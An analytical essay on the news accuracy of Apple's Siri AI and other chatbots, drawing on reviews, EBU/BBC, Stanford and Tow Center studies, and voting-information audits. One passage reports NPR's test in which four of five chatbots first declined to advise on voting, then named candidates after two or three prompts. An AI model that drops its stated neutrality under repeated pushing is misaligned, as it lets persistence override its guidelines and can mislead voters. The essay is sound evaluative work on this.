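Most published tests of Siri AI took place before the public release on September 14, and most had little to do with news. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims* repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's June presentation, which relied on personal data, and found the assistant useful. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* reused requests from an old Siri demonstration, such as finding a romantic Italian restaurant near the office. Siri AI handled that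 one "flawlessly", but the old version had always had trouble with "near my office".

The concise, accurate answers that iDrop News got in June were on subjects that websites have had years to cover well, unlike the death toll from a derailment that happened this morning.

The most relevant result for news came from Voorhees in July. *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a collection of early reviews, quotes his finding that Siri AI's world knowledge was "roughly 2-3 weeks stale in some places". An assistant with a gap like that would lack any information about the derailment rather than give the wrong toll.

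The gap can't have affected every subject. That same month, the tester in Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* asked about World Cup results, and Siri AI "just answered" instead of showing a list of websites. It also took a follow-up question about red cards. Football results are among the easiest news to report, though, because the score is undisputed and doesn't change after the match. Scire's test for Nieman Lab showed that by November 30, Siri AI could link to a page apparently less than four hours old. So Apple may have fixed the problem, or Voorhees may have asked about subjects that its software covered badly.

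Techlicious also found a minor case of Siri AI giving an outdated answer. When asked for the latest transaction in the tester's messages, Siri AI returned a payment from earlier that day that was not the most recent. After the tester objected, it looked again and found the right one. The correction depended on the tester already knowing the answer, whereas a user asking about the derailment at 2 p.m. would have no particular reason to object to "twelve".

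The best check of whether Siri AI reports its sources faithfully comes from Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, because the tester knew the sources much better than most users would. The tester asked Siri AI to find an Audi's efficiency results in one of the tester's own reviews and compare them with those for a Lucid the tester had also reviewed. The results were accurate. But this was a single request, and efficiency figures in a published review don't change during the day as news can, so it didn't test whether Siri AI keeps up with changing news. Tom's Guide also found that Siri AI "stumbles a lot with follow up questions".

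Other reviewers in *Siri AI Beta* had mixed experiences. Dan Moren found it impressively capable at times but prone to "errors in understanding, hallucinations, and so on". Federico Viticci's main complaint was inconsistency. Siri AI sometimes failed on a spoken question, then answered it when he typed it seconds later. By August 4, Benjamin Mayo considered it good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use.

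Inconsistent answers make a small test hard to interpret. If Siri AI can fail to answer a question and then answer it correctly seconds later, one correct answer about the derailment doesn't guarantee that the next person to ask will get the same one. A tester would have to ask Siri AI each question several times.

### Tests of the released version

David Pogue's 125 tests in September remain the largest published set of requests to the released version. Snell describes "some surprising successes and a few failures", and the failures he mentions involve Siri AI's connections to other apps, including Health. He gives no overall score and does not say how many requests were about current news or whether Pogue compared any answers with their sources.

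Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of accuracy on news if most of the requests were about other things. Suppose five of the 125 requests were about current events and Siri AI answered all five correctly. An assistant that gets one in five news questions wrong would still do that about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Pogue concluded that Siri AI replaces most Google searches and advised readers to "learn to trust it". That advice is sensible for timers and calendar entries, because users soon notice mistakes. But they may never notice an error about the derailment. In its licence, Apple itself recommends checking what AI produces.

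Only three published questions to the released version seem to have clearly concerned current news. Scire asked all three and did not report checking the answers against their sources.

In January 2025, Paul Kafasis tested the old Siri by asking it who had won each Super Bowl. MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025) reports that Siri named the right winner for 20 of the 58 games played by then, or 34%, and wrongly credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 wins. The test was simple to score and anyone could repeat it, because the questions were fixed and the answers were known. The results have no bearing on Siri AI, which Apple rebuilt completely. Such a test can measure whether answers are accurate but not whether they are up to date, because past Super Bowl winners never change.

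Testing "even more accurate" would take far more questions. If the agreements cut the share of wrong news answers from 10% to 8%, a tester would need about 3,200 questions before the change and another 3,200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% would take about 80 before and 80 after. So independent testers could probably confirm a dramatic improvement but not a modest one. They would also need answers from before Siri AI began using the partners' reporting under the agreements. Apple could run the comparison itself by asking the same questions with the partner reporting switched on and off.

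### The $250 million advertising settlement

Apple's earlier promises about Siri led to a lawsuit. In 2024 Apple advertised a version that would understand a user's personal context. One example, according to heise online's *AI delays with Siri*, was finding out when your mother's flight lands. Apple postponed these features in March 2025 and added a disclaimer to its web pages.

According to a report quoted by Willison (2025), Robby Walker, an Apple executive responsible for Siri, told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Apple has since replaced that system, but the figure suggests that Apple measures how often Siri works. Apple probably has a similar figure for Siri AI's news answers.

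MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) reports that Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the US class action. The case did not concern the accuracy of news. Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?* attributes the settlement to Apple's marketing of features that never arrived.

ChannelNews' *Apple Hit With Embarrassing AI Backdown* reports that the US National Advertising Division, which reviews advertising for the industry, also objected to Apple describing Apple Intelligence features as "available now" and asked it to stop. Apple had released the features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, and the division found that the claim lacked support when Apple first made it. The division could check that claim against the release dates, but to check "even more timely and accurate" it would need error rates that Apple hasn't published.

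## Whether licensed news and source links make AI answers more accurate

In its November press release, Apple claims that licensed news will help make Siri AI's answers more accurate. Apple has published no error rates, so the best evidence comes from tests of other assistants, and it supports only part of the claim. A chatbot answers questions about recent events far better with web search than without it, but nobody seems to have shown that a licensing agreement improves the answers further.

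### The argument behind the agreements

Apple hasn't explained why the agreements should improve accuracy, but the argument presumably has four premises:

1. A partner publisher's report is right.
2. Apple's software retrieves that report when someone asks about its subject.
3. The model restates the report faithfully.
4. The source link lets the user check the answer.

Suppose the Gazette becomes a partner and reports that bus fares will rise to $2.50 on January 1. If all four premises hold, a user who asks about fares gets the right figure and can confirm it in the Gazette.

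Publishers get things wrong, and Apple hasn't said that it chooses partners for their accuracy. Even careful publishers produce material that nobody should treat as fact, such as satire. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters), gives an example. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Google's Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news. Licensed news can still make answers more accurate if it is more reliable than what the assistant would otherwise use. In the same study, ChatGPT relied on a Reddit thread to explain voting in eastern Germany, and Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. An AP story would have been a better source in both cases.

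Retrieval is the step most likely to fail. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated false claims before and after it published articles about those claims, so having a correct article on the web isn't enough to prevent the error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that US election procedures differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A search can therefore return a page that is correct for another county or year. Apple's agreements cover archives, which could make outdated results more likely. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was "underway" in Oxford.

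The best reply is that retrieval is also the step an agreement can improve most. A partner can give Apple articles that a crawler can't reach, along with their dates and corrections. If Apple's software misses the Gazette's report, it may also find the same fare on the bus company's site.

A licensing agreement does much less for faithfulness, because it gives Apple the article but doesn't change how the model summarizes it. Apple's false headlines about Netanyahu and Mangione came from accurate alerts. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation took place during his appeal. Newer models seem to make such mistakes less often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots almost always extracted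 the right answer once they had retrieved a correct source.

A source link can help a user catch a mistake in an answer, but it can't make the answer more accurate, and most users don't try to check. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. EBU reports that checking everything in an answer could take a journalist several hours. The publisher's name may also make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens the link. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that found that the news brands an AI answer cites affect how far people trust it. Still, a link lets a user who only wants to confirm a bus fare do so in seconds, without having to search for the article first.

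### How good steps can produce a mediocre result

Each premise can be likely and the argument can still fail fairly often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Gazette's reports are right 97% of the time. When a report is right, Apple's software retrieves it 85% of the time. When the model has the right report, it restates it faithfully 95% of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is:

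0.97 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78

The table shows what would happen to 10,000 questions about stories the Gazette has covered.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| The Gazette's report is wrong | 300 |
| The report is right, but the software doesn't retrieve it | 1,455 |
| The software retrieves the right report, but the model misstates it | 412 |
| All three steps succeed | 7,833 |

The source link helps mainly with the 412 misstated answers. If users open the link for 5% of these answers, they will discover the mistake in about 21 of them. The link doesn't help when the Gazette is wrong or the software used an outdated page, because the linked page then agrees with the answer.

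The share of correct answers could be higher than 78%, because a failed step doesn't always produce a wrong answer. Suppose another page has the right information for 80% of the 1,455 questions where the software misses the Gazette's report, and the model restates it faithfully 95% of the time. That adds about 1,106 correct answers and raises the share to 89%.

Multiplying the steps' average success rates also gives the wrong result when the steps tend to fail on the same questions. Breaking news, for example, is harder for the reporter, the search software and the model. Suppose half of all questions are easy and every step always works for them, while each step works 70% of the time for the hard half. All three steps then succeed for every easy question and 34% of the hard ones (0.7³), or 67% of all questions. Each step works 85% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives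 only 61% (0.85³).

Multiplying figures from different studies without checking what each one counted is also a mistake. If a model restates each fact faithfully 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten facts has an 82% chance of being entirely faithful (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). So a study that counts errors per fact can report a much lower error rate than one that counts faulty answers, even if the models are equally good.

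### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

The newest of these tests covers voting rules, such as registration deadlines. These rules suit the argument well because election offices publish the right answers, so a chatbot's mistake usually comes from retrieval or the model.

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the US public broadcaster NPR on November 2 that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The figures come from a continuing study of seven chatbots and AI search tools by Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a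 deadline.

Accuracy varied widely among the seven chatbots. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers worked partly through an API, the interface developers use. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. If that comparison was sound, Anthropic's explanation accounts for little of the error rate. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

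NPR also ran its own test, which was about neutrality more than accuracy. It asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair criticism of NPR's test, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT got one voting question in ten wrong. Meta gave a general statement about its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

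### Same-day news, with and without search

Suzgun and colleagues tested how accurately six chatbots answered questions about the news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they took articles from six regional BBC services and had a language model write 25 multiple-choice questions per service. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure or a place. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, and 88.1% of the 12,600 answers were right.

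The researchers told the chatbots to cite their sources. The table also includes figures on citations of the BBC from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary of the same research.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Responses with a link | Responses linking to the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
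| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

Chatbots that linked to sources more often weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-5 gave a link in almost every response but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest links and ranked third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship, but a link is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

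These scores overstate how accurate the chatbots are in ordinary use, because users don't normally get five options to choose from. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked questions both with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without them.

When the researchers switched off search for the questions about the US and Canada, accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the chatbot. Grok 4 went from less than one error a day on 25 questions to about 12. Because only the search changed, this is strong evidence that giving a model current news makes its answers more accurate.

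Search can also lead a chatbot to answer when it shouldn't. EBU cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which asked chatbots about false claims in the news. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later, as they adopted live search, and they repeated more false information. The chatbots also changed in other ways during that year, so this is weaker evidence than the test with search switched off.

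Most of the remaining errors came from retrieval. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and attributed 581 to the chatbot not finding relevant material. In another 490, the chatbot found a page on the right subject but with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Together, these two causes account for 71.5% of the errors. A chatbot misread the correct source in only 49 cases.

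The kinds of mistake behind Apple's false headlines were also rare. In 67 answers, a chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, as Apple's summary did with Nadal. In 23, it dropped a crucial qualifier, which is roughly how Apple's summary turned an arrest warrant for Netanyahu into an arrest. The multiple-choice format probably hides some of these errors, because a chatbot can't choose "Netanyahu arrested" if that isn't one of the options.

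Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much worse result. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on subjects including politics, healthcare and foreign affairs, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. Part of the difference comes from what the two studies counted, since a long answer has more chances to contain an error than an answer to a multiple-choice question. Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure combines all three, so it is of little use for judging accuracy.

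### Questions with a false assumption

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how AI handles such errors, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". For example, the BBC had described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One wrong option repeated the BBC's description of the dead.

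Four chatbots answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly. On the altered questions, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 only 19%. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so 19% isn't an estimate of how GPT-5 handles ordinary users' mistakes. But even when a partner's article is accurate and the software retrieves it, the model may fit the article's contents to the user's false assumption.

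*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a contrasting result. NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on propaganda, and the chatbots challenged the false claims more often. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the false claim.

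The two results are compatible. When a false claim spreads widely, journalists publish refutations that a search can find. They don't do this for one user's mistake, such as mixing up the victims and survivors of an avalanche. Siri AI may therefore do better with famous falsehoods than with a user's own small mistakes, although Full Fact's results show that a published refutation doesn't always help.

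### Sourcing and accuracy in the 2025 studies

The EBU and BBC study is older, but it scored complete answers instead of multiple-choice responses. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found a significant fault in 45% of them.

Sourcing faults affected 31% of answers and factual faults 20%, and some answers had both. A sourcing fault could be a missing link or a link to a page that didn't support the claim, so the claim might still be true.

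| Assistant | Any significant fault | Significant sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants were much closer on factual accuracy, with significant faults in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's poor overall score came mostly from its sourcing. Excluding Gemini, about 18% of answers had sourcing faults, and sourcing no longer stands out as the biggest problem.

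The way the broadcasters asked the questions may have contributed. They began each one with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible." Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles, and the EBU suggests the request may have caused this. Few ordinary users would phrase a question that way. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

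The study gives a rough measure of faithfulness. Of the answers that used a participating broadcaster as a source, 15% misrepresented the broadcaster's content through a significant inaccuracy. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant fault in a quotation. These rates seem high next to the 49 misreadings in the 2026 test, but the journalists judged every claim in an answer, and the models were older.

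Assistants did worst on questions about changing events. Excluding sourcing faults, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants sometimes combined articles from different dates. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

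An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant faults in 51% of 362 answers. When the BBC evaluated another 237 answers for the joint study, the share was 37%. Most of the improvement was in areas other than accuracy. The share with significant accuracy faults fell only from 31% to 25%, which could well be chance with samples this small. The questions and the assistant versions also changed between the two rounds.

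### Publishers with licensing agreements

The closest thing to a test of licensing comes from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In February 2025, its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

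Accuracy varied widely among the publishers that had agreements with the companies behind the tools. Time, which had agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle was covered by its owner Hearst's agreement with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link. The Texas Tribune had a partnership with Perplexity, but Perplexity Pro linked to copies on other sites for three of its ten excerpts. In Scire's test, Siri AI likewise linked to a Yahoo News copy of a USA TODAY Co. article.

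The Tow Center concluded that licensing doesn't guarantee accurate citation. Its results clearly support that, but they don't show that licensing has no effect. A score of one out of ten excerpts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Time may have done well because of its agreements, or because many other sites mention its articles. The test also measured whether a tool could find and credit an article, not whether it could answer a news question correctly.

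In Suzgun and colleagues' results, the three most accurate chatbots linked to the BBC more often than the others, which did so very rarely or never. Access to a publisher's articles may therefore help, particularly when the questions come from those articles. But Grok 4 linked to the BBC four times as often as Gemini 3 Flash and was slightly less accurate. Most of the facts were evidently available elsewhere, since Claude reached 90.4% accuracy without linking to the BBC at all.

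Licensing may not explain these differences. Stanford HAI notes that Grok has no publicly known agreement with the BBC. The BBC restricts crawlers and has threatened legal action against AI companies that take its work without permission, so a company that obeys those restrictions will cite the BBC less.

Licensing seems to affect which publishers appear. Suzgun and colleagues cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no BBC content in ChatGPT's answers about UK news and attributed this to licensing. Readers may care which publishers appear even if the answers are equally accurate, because some reporting, such as a local paper's investigation, may exist nowhere else.

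The 2026 error counts also give a rough idea of how many errors better access could prevent. The six chatbots were wrong 11.9% of the time. If an agreement prevented every case in which a chatbot found nothing relevant, the error rate would fall to about 7.3%. If it also prevented every case in which the chatbot found a page with different details, the rate would fall to about 3.4%. No real agreement would come close to that, because many of those failures involved articles the chatbot could have found without one.

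A test of one assistant with and without its licensed articles would be much better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one.

### What carries over to Siri AI

Siri AI is more likely to share other chatbots' kinds of failure than their failure rates. Like them, it searches for passages and has a language model write from them, so it can also retrieve the wrong page or accept a false assumption. Voting deadlines and death tolls are probably risky subjects for it too. The size of the risk depends on Apple's models, its index and its instructions to the model. The differences between chatbots in the voting study show how much such things can matter.

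Neither Gemini 3 Flash's 95.6% score nor the sourcing faults found in 72% of Gemini's answers in 2025 measure Siri AI, even though Apple bases its current models on Google's. Google's products use Google's search and instructions, while Apple has its own crawler and adapts the models for its own assistant. Results also vary widely within Gemini. In 2025, 42% of the Gemini app's answers had no link to a specific page, but Gemini 3 Flash gave a link in 98.3% of its responses in the 2026 test, which used a newer model and explicitly asked for citations.

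Siri AI's short answers may be a weakness. Copilot gave the shortest answers in the 2025 study and had the most trouble with context, with significant faults in 23% of its answers. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) also describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement. A user who asks Siri AI about a death toll while driving may hear the number but not the warning that it is provisional.

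Accuracy may also depend on language. In the 2026 test, it was 79% for Hindi and between 89% and 91% for the other five languages, partly because the chatbots used English pages that gave different details. The chatbots did almost as well in French as in English. Siri AI doesn't yet support Hindi, but it does support Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, which the test left out. Since Apple's named partners publish mostly in English, their articles could displace better local reporting in those languages.

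Apple's agreements may also help more than the earlier ones did. If Apple receives articles directly from publishers, it could avoid some of the linking problems the Tow Center found. According to Voorhees, Hearst is also one of Apple's partners. If that agreement covers the San Francisco Chronicle, repeating the Chronicle test on Siri AI would be an easy start.

The BBC is also a partner, which would complicate a repeat of the 2026 test. Siri AI might have permission to use the articles that the questions came from, while some competitors would not. It could then score higher than those competitors without being better at answering questions about other publishers' news.
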